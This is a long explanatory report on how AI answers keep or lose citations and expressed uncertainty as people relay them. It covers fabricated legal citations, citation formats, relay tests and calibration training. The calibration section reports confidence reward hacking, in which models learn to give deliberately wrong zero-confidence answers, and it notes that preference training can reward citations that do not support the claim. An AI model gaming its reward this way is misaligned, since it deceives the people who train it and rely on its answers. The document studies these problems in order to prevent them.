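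Writers' habits can also change. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that the share of press releases overstating a correlation fell from 28% in 2014 to 13% in 2015, after the first study by Sumner and colleagues was widely publicized. The fall may have other causes, and the corresponding decrease in news stories was not statistically significant.

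Editing does not always remove doubt. When the clinicians Zhou and colleagues studied reworded AI drafts, they added more hedges than they removed, though a salesperson may have less reason to be cautious.

Length is a more serious problem. The three rewritten drafts above have 133 words in total, compared with 86 in the originals, and their first sentences are more than twice as long. A busy intermediary may ask a model to shorten them, and the model may then drop the doubt. Designers can reduce this risk by offering a short version that still contains it:

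- The supplier expects to deliver your chairs on Friday, June 19.
- Overtime fell by 18% in two branches this spring.
- Northline saves money only if we keep more than 400 users.

These sentences are about as long as the original first sentences. The second no longer mentions the software and the third omits the amount saved, but the evidence supports each sentence.

Designers should also want some editing. An employee who reads in a draft that the supplier hasn't confirmed the date knows whom to call. If she calls and learns that the chairs have shipped, she should delete the doubt and give the client a firm date.

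## Writing citations that can still be checked after copying

A citation lets the final reader check a claim without trusting whoever sent it. For that to work, the source must exist and support the claim, and readers must be able to find it from the text they receive. AI answers can fail on any of these points, and a test that catches one kind of failure often misses the others.

### Sources that don't exist

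The best-known invented sources come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. Two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, and kept defending them after their opponents said the decisions didn't exist. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned both lawyers.

One of the fake decisions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, then spread through the ruling that exposed it. Castel attached its text as an example, with a "do not cite" watermark. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), the legal databases Westlaw and Lexis both imported the fake text and added links to its citations, which pointed to other fake cases. Within a few days they had replaced the text with an image. The watermark was a disclaimer, but it didn't stop the databases from relaying the text as if it were law.

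Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, when Robert (2026) profiled him in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by November 23. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200, although the count may rise if he finds some decisions late. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, and says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

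Matthew Lee, a British barrister, is less reassured. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), he writes that he had expected better technology to solve the problem by now and was wrong. His UK collection reached 100 entries in October, some of them only suspected cases. Both views can be right, because a few thousand cases are a tiny share of the world's court filings, but each one takes up a court's time. Both collections include only errors that someone noticed, so neither shows how many invented citations went undetected.

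Invented sources have also reached governments and businesses. In October 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government. The report cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...* (Hale, June 2026) describes similar problems at KPMG. Clients pay such firms partly to be able to rely on a report without repeating the research, so they have little reason to look up its references.

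*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 citations from 2025 alone were hallucinated. Preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of them. Researchers and journal editors know how to look up a reference and still let these through, so an office worker forwarding an email is unlikely to do better.

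### Real sources that don't support the claim

A fake source is fairly easy to expose because a search for it finds nothing, but it's much harder to notice when a real source is cited for something it doesn't contain. Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, found many such citations when it reviewed its participants' work.

Wiki Education ran 3,078 new articles written since 2022 through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, which flagged 178 of them, or about 6%. Staff spent a month in summer 2025 comparing the flagged articles with their sources. Only 7% of the flagged articles had invented references, the problem staff had expected to find. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that the cited source didn't contain the information attributed to it. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed, according to Wiki Education's *Generative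 AI and Wikipedia editing*.

These figures describe articles a detector selected, so they aren't an error rate for AI text in general. Pangram may be better at spotting text that people pasted without editing, which would make the sample worse than AI-assisted writing as a whole. People miscite sources too, and Wiki Education gives no failure rate for the 2,900 articles Pangram didn't flag. The articles also predate the current generation of models. Still, the review shows that checking only whether sources exist would have missed most of the problem in these articles.

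Wiki Education's July 2026 update, *Generative AI and Wikipedia*, reports that Pangram now flags just over 10% of the content that students in the program add. The share peaked in spring 2025 and fell after the organization began training and warning participants. When Pangram flags text in a live article, staff remove it and ask the contributor to quote the source paragraph behind each claim. The text can return only if the contributor does so. Wiki Education has no good way to measure how much AI text Pangram misses, so some of the decline could be due to better-disguised text.

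Lawyers make the same kind of error. In a ruling, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) described a motion that cited a real case, *Terramar*, on a court's power to settle disputes over discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. *Terramar* was about a motion to dismiss and didn't involve discovery.

In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a later case in the same court, a false claim remained in a brief after it was corrected. The plaintiffs' lawyers had used an AI tool to revise the brief, and on January 27, 2026, their opponents pointed out invented citations and quotations in it. The plaintiffs filed a corrected version the next day. According to Vice Chancellor Lori Will's letter in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), the correction "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis." For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton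 Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage a company almost always have a financial stake in its success. *Perconti* is a real case, but it is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea.

Quotation marks are reliability information because they show that the words are exactly the source's. Deleting them removed that signal but left the claim and the citation that seemed to support it. Readers of the corrected brief had less reason to be suspicious than readers of the original, because they no longer had a quotation to look up.

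*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer who signed the brief chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior attorney and a paralegal. The court later ordered him to pay $2,500. It did not penalize the firm, which had a written policy on reviewing AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

Some judges and commentators think that errors like these are replacing invented cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which said in February that the problem "now often manifests as false quotes" or false statements of law. This is plausible, but none of these accounts tracks the number of misstated cases over time. Courts may notice them more now that there are fewer invented ones. Either way, as invented cases become rarer, checking that a case exists will miss a larger share of the remaining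 errors.

### Markers and links that stop working

A good citation can also break on its way to the final reader. In many chatbots, a citation begins as a code that only the chatbot's own software can interpret. OpenAI's *Citation formatting*, a guide for developers, describes the process:

1. The application gives each source an ID, such as `turn0file1`.
2. The model writes that ID after a claim, between special characters that mark it as a citation.
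3. The application finds the marker, looks up the source and replaces the marker with a link.

If the last step fails, the code stays in the text. On OpenAI's developer forum, a user complained in *Why is ChatGPT adding content references?* that ChatGPT kept ending scripts with `::contentReference[oaicite:0]{index=0}`. Another user found a similar string in the middle of a database query, in *Citation markers are added as code, in code examples*.

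Suppose an employee pastes this into an email to a customer:

> The warranty covers water damage. `contentReference[oaicite:1]{index=1}`

The number in the code refers to a list of sources in the employee's chat. The customer doesn't have that list, so she can't click the code or find anything useful by searching for it. The employee probably can't recover the source either after closing the chat.

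Most people who notice such a string will delete it. Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing warns against doing only that, because broken markup can point to less visible problems, and cleaning it up may only make them harder to detect. In the warranty email, deleting the string would leave a normal-looking sentence with no source.

Citations can also fail when the software works properly. Pasting as plain text keeps a link's visible label but not its address, so a link labeled "2" becomes a stray number. Some products store the most useful details outside the answer. The format in Glean's *Deep Linked Citations*, for example, puts the page number and the quoted passage in separate data fields. An application can display them next to the answer, but someone who copies only the sentence loses them.

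A working link can also lead to the wrong source. UNC Law Library reports that both legal databases have occasionally linked a fake case to a real one with the same citation. A reader who clicked the link would find a real decision and might not notice that it was a different case.

If people may copy text one sentence at a time, it is safer to put each citation at the end of the sentence it supports than at the end of the paragraph. OpenAI's guide includes sample instructions for both placements, though the set that puts citations at the end of the paragraph makes an exception for long paragraphs.

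### Why a citation makes a claim more convincing

A citation helps readers check a claim, and it also signals confidence in the claim. It implies that someone looked for evidence and found it, and readers may respond to that even if they never open the source. Appeals to unnamed authority, which are common in chat logs, imply the same thing.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how much the effect of citations on trust depends on what they link to. They had 303 people ask a chatbot any questions they liked and rate how much they trusted each answer. Some participants saw answers with no citations, and others saw answers with one or five numbered citations. The citations were relevant search results for some participants and random links taken from other people's questions for the rest.

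People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant ones, but they could see a citation's web address only by moving the mouse over its number, so most of that difference presumably came from the few people who looked. Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%). They trusted the answers they checked less, perhaps because doubt had led them to check.

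The experiment shows that a citation can raise trust without supporting the claim. But the random links were attached to ordinary ChatGPT answers, many of which were probably right, so the experiment doesn't show how often this trust leads people to believe something false.

*Search Arena* (2025) found a similar pattern when users voted between answers from AI models that search the web. Irrelevant citations raised an answer's appeal almost as much as supporting ones did (0.27 versus 0.29 on the study's statistical scale), while citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Training a model on such votes could therefore teach it to add citations whether or not they support the claim.

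People who judge answers about scientific literature seem more discerning about citations. In *SciArena* (2025), they clearly preferred citations that supported the claims they were attached to. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) analyzed votes from the same platform and found that more citations slightly reduced an answer's chance of winning, while more varied ones slightly raised it. These voters may know their subject better or read more carefully. A customer asking about her warranty is probably more like Search Arena's users, although none of these votes measured what people ended up believing.

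People who use a chatbot directly rarely open its sources, even when it takes one click. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that users interacted with references most on ChatGPT, where they hovered over about 22% and clicked about 12%. Users were satisfied with the answers, even those from systems whose references were less accurate. A final reader who receives a bare citation number instead of a link is even less likely to see the source.

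Citations can also make people more careful. *When Should I Trust This?* summarizes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources raised people's confidence in their responses, and those who verified the sources got better at telling when to rely on the AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes apparently the same experiment and notes that citations were associated with less reliance on wrong answers. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

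Some of this difference may come from how citations present their evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened a small window showing the analysis behind a claim about data. Wrong claims seemed less accurate to people who had these citations than to people who saw the underlying code or no explanation. The researchers suggest that the window was easier to understand than code. A reader who can see the evidence next to the claim may notice that they don't match, whereas a bare citation number only indicates that evidence exists.

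A forwarded email has no such window, so the text itself has to include some of the evidence if the final reader is to compare the claim with it.

### What to include in the citation

A citation that still works after copying contains enough ordinary words for a stranger to find and judge the passage without a link. It has six parts:

| Part | What it lets the final reader do |
|---|---|
| Author or issuing body | Judge whether the source is in a position to know |
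| Title | Search for the source if the link is gone |
| Date or version | See whether something newer may have replaced it |
| Pinpoint (page, section or paragraph) | Find the passage without reading the whole document |
| Short quotation | Compare the claim with the source's own words |
| Note on what was opened | Know whether anyone, or any tool, has looked at the passage |

No one has tested this format on relayed AI text, but parts of it have some support. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) mentions evidence that people assess answers faster when a tool shows them the relevant passage than when they have to search the full text. Wiki Education relies on quotations because a contributor who can't find a paragraph to quote has probably discovered that the source doesn't support the claim.

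A pinpoint citation has to use numbering the reader can see. OpenAI's guide describes citing a whole document, a block of text or a range of lines, and recommends blocks for most systems. The line and block numbers often come from the copy prepared for the model. "Lines 8–13" won't help someone who opens the original PDF, so the product should convert them to a page or section number before anyone copies the answer out of the chat.

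A quotation should be short but include any condition that limits the claim. Models can invent quotations, but an invented quotation is easier to expose than an invented paraphrase because anyone with the document can search for the words.

The note on what the model opened needs the most care. The model may have read the passage, seen only a search preview, found the passage quoted elsewhere or produced the reference from memory. The citation can look the same in every case, though some of these justify much more trust than others. The model shouldn't write the note unaided, because it could falsely claim to have read a source as easily as it could invent one. The application can fill in the note from its record of the documents it retrieved. If it retrieved nothing, the answer shouldn't present the reference as a source.

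A citation can link to a source that opens but is still a poor one. When experts reviewed a government-funded service that answered questions before a referendum, they objected to a source in over a third of the answers based on web searches, nearly always because it was untrustworthy or irrelevant. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) reports that fluent, relevant answers sometimes rested on such sources. Naming the author or publisher in the text at least gives the final reader a chance to object to the source.

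Intermediaries may delete the note because it looks like something a chatbot wrote. In October 2026, Wikipedia's advice page listed hedging disclaimers about the availability of sources among the most common signs of new AI text. A specific note, such as "quoted from the 2024 edition; the 2026 edition was not available," is less likely to look like filler, and it gives the intermediary a reason to look for the newer edition.

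A citation with all six parts is too long for a casual email. The shortest useful version puts the source and the section or page in the sentence itself, as in "Section 4 of the March 2024 warranty terms lists water damage as covered." Names also tend to last longer than quotations when models repeatedly rewrite a text, so these details may be what survives of a full citation.

### A legal example

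Suppose a lawyer asks an AI tool whether she can leave citation checks to a paralegal when she files a brief in Delaware's Court of Chancery. The tool might write:

> Delaware doesn't allow paralegals to check citations (*Leiske v. Kidd*).

The case is real and concerns citation checks, so this sentence would survive a quick look. But the court never banned paralegals from checking citations. A better answer would be:

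> A lawyer who files in Delaware's Court of Chancery is responsible for verifying the citations, even if a paralegal has checked them. Vice Chancellor Lori Will wrote that "counsel cannot discharge those obligations by relying on a paralegal" (*Leiske v. Kidd*, C.A. No. 2025-0426-CDW (LWW), letter of July 1, 2026, page 5). The drafting tool opened this letter on December 1, 2026. A lawyer should read page 5 before relying on the letter.

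The quotation would have exposed the error in the first version because it is about who is responsible, not who may help. The case number lets a reader find the letter even if a link breaks. Once the lawyer has read the page, she can delete the last two sentences.

The date also matters. In the July letter, the court ordered the lawyers to explain why it shouldn't sanction them. The decision on sanctions came later, so anyone using the letter as authority should read that ruling too.

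The same letter shows how to handle a source that the tool hasn't opened. It quotes Castel's line about fake opinions from *Mata*. If the tool has seen the line only there, it should write:

> *Mata v. Avianca*, 678 F. Supp. 3d 443, 461 (S.D.N.Y. 2023), as quoted in *Leiske v. Kidd*, note 20.

The numbers identify volume 678 of a series of court reports, the page where the decision starts (443) and the page with the quotation (461). Without the final phrase, the citation would imply that the tool had read *Mata* itself.

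### A business example

A manager wants to know how soon her company can leave a contract with a supplier called Eastgate. The company and the contract are invented, but the quoted wording comes from a sample document in OpenAI's guide. The AI tool drafts this message for her to send to the finance director, with a small numbered link at the end:

> We can leave the Eastgate contract with 30 days' notice.

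After she pastes it as plain text, the director sees a confident sentence followed by a stray number. The sentence also omits a condition. A version that he could check would be:

> Under section 9.2 of the Eastgate service agreement (March 3, 2026, page 14), ending the contract without giving a reason "requires thirty (30) days' written notice, unless superseded by a customer-specific addendum." The drafting tool opened the agreement but had no access to any addendum. The legal team can confirm whether we signed one.

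The doubt is now part of the quotation. Someone who shortens this message may still drop the words after "notice", but only by cutting the quotation in half. The note describes what remains unknown. Replacing it with "there is no addendum" would be wrong, because the tool never had the files that would show whether one exists.

A citation to the whole agreement would have been true but not very useful. In the sample document, the sentence about notice sits next to one about automatic renewal and another about pricing exceptions. The director might have found the renewal terms first and concluded that the contract ran for another year. If he needs only one line, the manager could send this:

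> Section 9.2 of the Eastgate agreement requires 30 days' written notice unless we signed an addendum.

### What automatic checks catch and miss

Software can test some parts of a citation before anyone relays it. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers a free tool, Citation Lookup, that finds the case a legal citation points to. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains that a version for developers checks every citation in a brief against more than 18 million in the organization's records and flags any it can't find. This would have caught the invented cases in *Mata*. A flagged case may still be real, because the records may not include it or the citation may contain a typing error.

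Different errors need different checks. The table combines Hicks's advice with one further check, searching for quoted words:

| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the citation | Cases that don't exist | Real cases that don't support the claim |
| Search the case for the quoted words | Invented quotations | False paraphrases, and real quotations taken out of context |
| Use a citator (a service that tracks how later courts treated a case) | Cases that a court has overturned or set aside | Valid cases that the text misdescribes |
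| Read the passage | Claims that the passage doesn't support | Later decisions that changed the law |

The correction in *Leiske* moved an error from the second row of this table to the fourth. Software could have searched *Perconti* for the quoted sentence and reported that it wasn't there. After the lawyers removed the quotation marks, someone had to read the case to find the error. A product that always quotes its sources therefore makes its mistakes easier for software to find.

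Passing one check can make a citation look safer than it is. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* points out that a real case cited for the wrong proposition passes a search in KeyCite, Westlaw's citator, and may pass a quick skim if it concerns a related area of law. An intermediary who sees "citation verified" beside such a case may assume the software confirmed the claim. The label should say what the software checked and what the reader still needs to check, for example "This case exists. Check that page 5 supports the sentence."

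Connecting a model to a legal database doesn't remove the need for these checks. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Those tools have probably improved since, but Hicks cites newer research in which even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

Most business documents have no equivalent of a national collection of court records, but a company can still check that a cited file exists, that the section number is right and that the quoted words appear there. A second model could judge whether the passage supports the claim, and Wiki Education is looking for an automated check of this kind for Wikipedia. That model would also make mistakes, so a person should still read the passage when an error would be serious. This may take a minute or two, since the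 quotation and section number are already in the text.

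## Testing and training for confidence that survives relay

Much of the advice on how to word doubt and where to place it rests on inference, but a product team can test it by having people pass on the product's answers and then asking the recipients what they believe.

### A relay test

This procedure adapts Graeber and colleagues' retelling experiment to AI answers:

1. Collect claims that the team knows to be true or false. A shop could use a few hundred past customer questions that it has since settled, such as whether an order arrived on the promised date. The model answers them using only the information it would have had at the time.
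2. Write each answer in the competing formats. The claim and the model's confidence in it stay the same, and only the wording or position of the doubt changes.
3. Have people and models relay the answers. Each person sees one format and gets an ordinary task with a deadline, such as replying to six customers in ten minutes. They can paste, retype or ask a model for help, as they would at work. Separately, models receive typical requests such as "shorten this".
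4. Ask final readers how likely each claim is to be true, from 0 to 100%. These are new people who see only the relayed message. Another group reads the original answers, which shows what readers believe before relay.
5. Compare readers' beliefs with the truth.

The test should hedge the same claims the product would hedge, including those it hedges by mistake, because a test with perfectly placed hedges would not show how misplaced ones affect acceptance of correct answers. In the experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, only 69% of the answers the system hedged were wrong, and acceptance of the correct answers it hedged fell from 87% to 49%.

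The instructions to intermediaries shouldn't mention accuracy or uncertainty. The on-screen reminder in the retelling experiment made people mention reliability far more often, so a similar instruction could make every format look better than it is. Both groups of readers should see the text as an email from the same employee. Otherwise, the groups might differ only because people trust a colleague more than a chatbot.

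Some answers also pass through software that has no way to record uncertainty. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* describes how an AI component may have several possible answers but has to pass on a single answer or a filled-in field, which the next component treats as settled. If a product fills in order records, the test should include those records, because a "delivery date" field may keep "June 19" and lose "not confirmed".

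The test also needs enough ratings. If ratings of similar claims have a standard deviation of 25 points, 100 ratings of firm claims and 100 of hedged ones are enough to estimate the gap between the two averages to within about 7 points. The real margin is wider, because one intermediary's wording affects everyone who reads that message. Recruiting more intermediaries is therefore better than having more people read each message.

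### Calibration error and retention

The team can compare formats on two measures. One is the final reader's calibration error, the average gap between her confidence and the claims' accuracy. The other is retention, the share of the difference between firm and hedged claims that is left after relay:

retention = (belief in firm claims − belief in hedged claims, after relay) / (the same gap before relay)

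A claim counts as hedged if the model hedged it in the original answer, even if the intermediary deleted the hedge. Graeber and colleagues measured the share lost, so their figure of 91% for reliability corresponds to a retention of 9%.

In an invented example, a model makes equal numbers of firm and hedged claims, and 90% of the firm claims and 55% of the hedged ones are right. For simplicity, readers are equally confident in all claims of one kind. Before the claims are passed on, readers are 90% confident in the firm ones and 55% confident in the hedged ones. Format A puts the doubts in a note at the end of the answer, and format B puts a specific reason for doubt in the same clause as the claim.

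| | Belief in firm claims | Belief in hedged claims | Gap | Retention | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before relay | 90% | 55% | 35 points | – | 0 points |
| Format A, after relay | 78% | 70% | 8 points | 23% | 13.5 points |
| Format B, after relay | 86% | 62% | 24 points | 69% | 5.5 points |

Average belief after relay is 74% for both formats, so a team that measured only overall trust in the messages would see no difference between the two.

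Format B does better on both measures, but a format can do well on one and badly on the other. If a format led readers to give every claim 72.5%, their calibration error would be zero, because 72.5% of the claims are true. But retention would also be zero, and readers couldn't tell which claims to check. A format that opened every message with a stern warning might lead readers to give firm claims 60% and hedged ones 25%. The gap would still be 35 points, so retention would be 100%, but readers' confidence in every claim would be 30 points too low.

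Retention also falls when an intermediary checks a hedged claim, finds it is true and deletes the hedge. This shrinks the gap even though readers' beliefs become more accurate, so the team should record such checks and analyze those claims separately.

Retention is a ratio, so it can be high even for a format that expressed little doubt to begin with. If readers had 80% confidence in firm claims and 76% in hedged ones before relay, keeping that 4-point gap would count as full retention. The team should also report the remaining gap in points.

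### Why the test needs human intermediaries

Testing with models is cheap enough to cover dozens of formats, but a test that used only models would miss much of what people do. People copy one sentence and leave out the next, forget to mention reliability in conversation, or delete "I'm not sure" because it makes them look uninformed. Some call the supplier and resolve the doubt.

The best format for models may therefore work poorly for people. A "probably" inside a sentence survives when someone pastes that sentence, but models often remove it when they rewrite. A separate sentence expressing doubt might survive a model's summary, but a hurried employee might leave it out of an email.

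Simulated readers also have limits. The model that Belem and colleagues used to detect certainty distortion predicted people's average judgment fairly well, but it compared two texts expressing the same claim, whereas a final reader sees one text and has to decide how much to believe it. Belem and colleagues note that other uses of their scale would need separate validation. A team could use models to narrow many formats to two or three, then have people relay and read those.

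### How preference data came to penalize hedges

If the test shows that a model's usual style leads people to convey the wrong level of confidence when they pass its answers on, a developer may want to retrain it. Earlier training often made the problem worse. Developers commonly train a chatbot with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new ones, and the chatbot learns to write text that scores well.

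*Relying on the Unreliable* tested an open-source reward model on answers about capital cities that differed in how they expressed confidence. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

The researchers traced this bias to the human choices used to train the reward model. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts people had rejected and 4.47% of those they had chosen. Emphatic phrases were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% versus 2.72%), so people seem to have disliked hedges without particularly liking strong claims. The differences are small, and some hedged answers may have lost because they were worse in other ways. Even so, the reward model had learned a large penalty for the hedge itself. GPT and Llama models of the time fit this explanation. Versions trained on human preferences used more emphatic phrases than hedges, while earlier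 versions used more hedges.

The same researchers found that overconfidence had lasting effects. Participants played 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant and got feedback after each round. Five of the first 20 answers were confident but wrong for one group, and hedged but right for another. In the later rounds, when the assistant's confidence matched its accuracy, the group that had seen confident errors scored 86%, compared with 98% for the group that had seen needless hedges. Each group started with only 25 people. The result suggests that forwarding a few answers without their hedges could make a reader worse at interpreting the sender's later messages, although the reader would rarely get such prompt feedback.

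Those models are old, but the bias has persisted. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that all the reward models tested significantly preferred direct but incorrect answers. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer contained a hedge. A correction to the models significantly reduced the bias in all of them.

### Training on a reader's forecasts

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model for answers that help people make accurate forecasts, rather than for answers that people like. They call a model linguistically calibrated if readers of its text can give calibrated probabilities for the answers to related questions.

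To teach a model to express confidence at all, researchers had it write many paragraphs on the same topic. A second model merged these into one, stating each claim with a confidence that reflected how often it had appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs named the same band, for example, the merged paragraph would express about 90% confidence in that name. They then trained the original model on the merged paragraphs.

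The next step was reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model toward outputs that earn a high reward. The model wrote a paragraph, and a simulated reader used it to assign probabilities to possible answers to a trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the true answer. At 60%, the reward would be about −0.5, and at 5% it would be about −3, so misleading the reader with a confident error lowered the reward far more than admitting doubt did. A further penalty kept the model close to its starting point, to discourage it from exploiting quirks of the simulated reader.

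Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in this way and compared it with a version trained only for accuracy. Human readers, who were told to ignore what they already knew, had a calibration error of 40.4 points with the accuracy-trained version, 16.3 after the first stage of the new training and 11.6 after both stages. Their answers were about 60% accurate with either finished model. Simulated readers' calibration error fell similarly, from 36.7 points to 10.8. The method also helped with biographies, which the training hadn't covered, although calibration error was still 26.6 points.

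The trained model's style would cause problems when people pass its output on. One biography includes "I estimate with 75% confidence that he has worked as a chief designer". An employee would probably reword this before sending it and might drop the number.

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) also trained models against a simulated listener that accepted or rejected each answer. They favored right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected, and treated accepted wrong answers as the worst outcome. They replaced the answer itself with a placeholder so that the listener would judge the phrasing. When people judged a trained model's answers, they accepted 47% fewer wrong ones without rejecting significantly more right ones. The model hedged more when uncertain, and used details and an authoritative tone when it was right.

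### Rewarding honest confidence

Newer methods have the model state a probability with each answer and score that probability directly. Ordinary training on questions with known answers rewards only correctness, so it encourages guessing just as most tests do. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a penalty for misplaced confidence:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

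Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the model's stated confidence. The penalty is the Brier score, a standard measure of how accurate probability forecasts are.

Suppose a model's answer about a warranty has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows what it earns by stating different levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
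|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The honest figure earns the most. More generally, if p is the chance that the answer is right, the average reward is

p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The subtracted term is zero only when q equals p, so honest confidence always scores best. The p² term grows with p, so the model also scores higher by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if reporting the honest probability gives the best expected score.

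Damani and colleagues tested this reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. On questions that required combining several facts, calibration error was 37 points after ordinary training and 3 points with the new reward, at nearly the same accuracy (63.0% and 62.1%). On math problems, the errors were 26 and 10 points. For models trained on the multi-fact questions, ordinary training raised the error on other datasets from 40 points to 46, while the new reward lowered it to 21.

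The weight of the penalty matters. If the reward consists only of the penalty, an honest answer with a 60% chance of being right earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence loses nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. They showed that it happens in practice by training a smaller Qwen model on questions with some of the source passages missing:

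| Reward | Accuracy, easy questions | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With a doubled penalty, an honest attempt earns less on average than giving up whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. Accuracy therefore fell by a larger proportion on harder questions. Doubling the penalty did little harm on one set of math problems but reduced accuracy to almost zero on another, so a developer who tests on a single dataset could miss the flaw.

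Band and colleagues avoided this problem without rewarding correctness separately. They scored the probability the reader gave the true answer, so a deliberately wrong paragraph would have lowered the reward.

Other methods use similar rewards. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has the model state its confidence and averages a reward over many levels of acceptable risk. If all levels are equally likely, the result is again correctness minus a Brier penalty. Tan and colleagues prove that the confidence targets Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests can also produce rewards that don't encourage giving up. *ConfTuner* (2025) uses a version of the Brier score to fine-tune the probabilities a model assigns to different confidence values. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence the model states during its reasoning.

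Tan and colleagues also designed rewards that make a model lean toward overconfidence or underconfidence. In the retelling experiment, strong forecasts lost credibility while weak ones gained it. If a developer trained a model to be underconfident to make up for the hedges that intermediaries delete, it would sound less sure of everything, and final readers would trust its best-supported claims even less.

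### A proposal for adding the intermediary

These methods reward a model for the confidence it states or for what its first reader believes. If it states its confidence as a separate number, an intermediary who copies only the answer leaves that number behind. The following proposal would instead reward the model for what the final reader believes:

1. The model answers a question whose true answer the developer knows.
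2. A simulated intermediary performs an ordinary task with the answer, such as copying one sentence into an email, shortening it, or retelling it without access to the original.
3. A simulated final reader sees only the result and assigns probabilities to the possible answers.
4. A proper scoring rule compares these probabilities with the truth. The score trains the model that wrote the original answer, while the intermediary and reader stay fixed.

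The simulated intermediaries should behave like the people in the relay test. If 40% of those people copied only the first sentence, 40% of the simulated intermediaries should do the same.

A scoring rule can account for both calibration and retention. In the earlier example, the average Brier penalty would be 0.169 for readers with the original beliefs, 0.187 with format A and 0.172 with format B. It would be 0.199 for readers who gave every claim 72.5%, even though their calibration error is zero. The choice between the two formats affects the score much less than whether any single claim happens to be true, so training would need far more relays than people could perform.

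One danger is that the model learns to hedge everything. The scoring rule discourages doubt about nearly certain claims, but it doesn't penalize tedious text. If simulated intermediaries delete half of all hedges at random and the model expresses the same doubt three times, there is an 88% chance that at least one hedge survives. Real intermediaries would probably find the repetition annoying and cut all three.

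*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, discourages systematic hedging by limiting words such as "possibly" and "appears", with a higher limit for longer descriptions. Each hedge over the limit cuts the reward by about 10%, and five cut it by about 39%. In relayed text, such a penalty could bring back the old bias against hedges, because it applies whether or not the doubt is justified. A better safeguard would be to check whether final readers still believe the firm claims. If their confidence in claims that are right 90% of the time falls to 75% during training, the model may be hedging too much.

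A model can also avoid errors by becoming vague. Band and colleagues noticed that, when writing biographies, their trained models made a higher proportion of imprecise claims, which still counted as correct. The simulated reader should therefore have to answer questions that matter to a real reader, such as what date an order will arrive, so that "sometime this summer" earns little credit.

The model might also learn phrasing that works on simulated readers but not on people. Liao and colleagues compared paragraphs that GPT-6 Astra had only polished with ones it had revised to address a reviewer's likely concerns. AI reviewers scored the revised paragraphs 1.22 points higher on a 10-point scale. When the researchers removed only the added qualifications from revisions by four models, the scores fell by 0.82 points on average. But four doctoral students found GPT-6 Astra's revised paragraphs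 harder to read and thought their authors sounded less certain (3.38 out of 5, compared with 4.35 for the polished versions). Most of the added qualifications that annotators checked were redundant, so training a model to satisfy those AI reviewers could teach it to add doubts that people don't need.

Other AI reviewers may react differently. *Style over Substance?* (2026) reports that models reviewing papers consistently penalized additional hedging. The style a model learns could therefore depend on which model is used as the reader.

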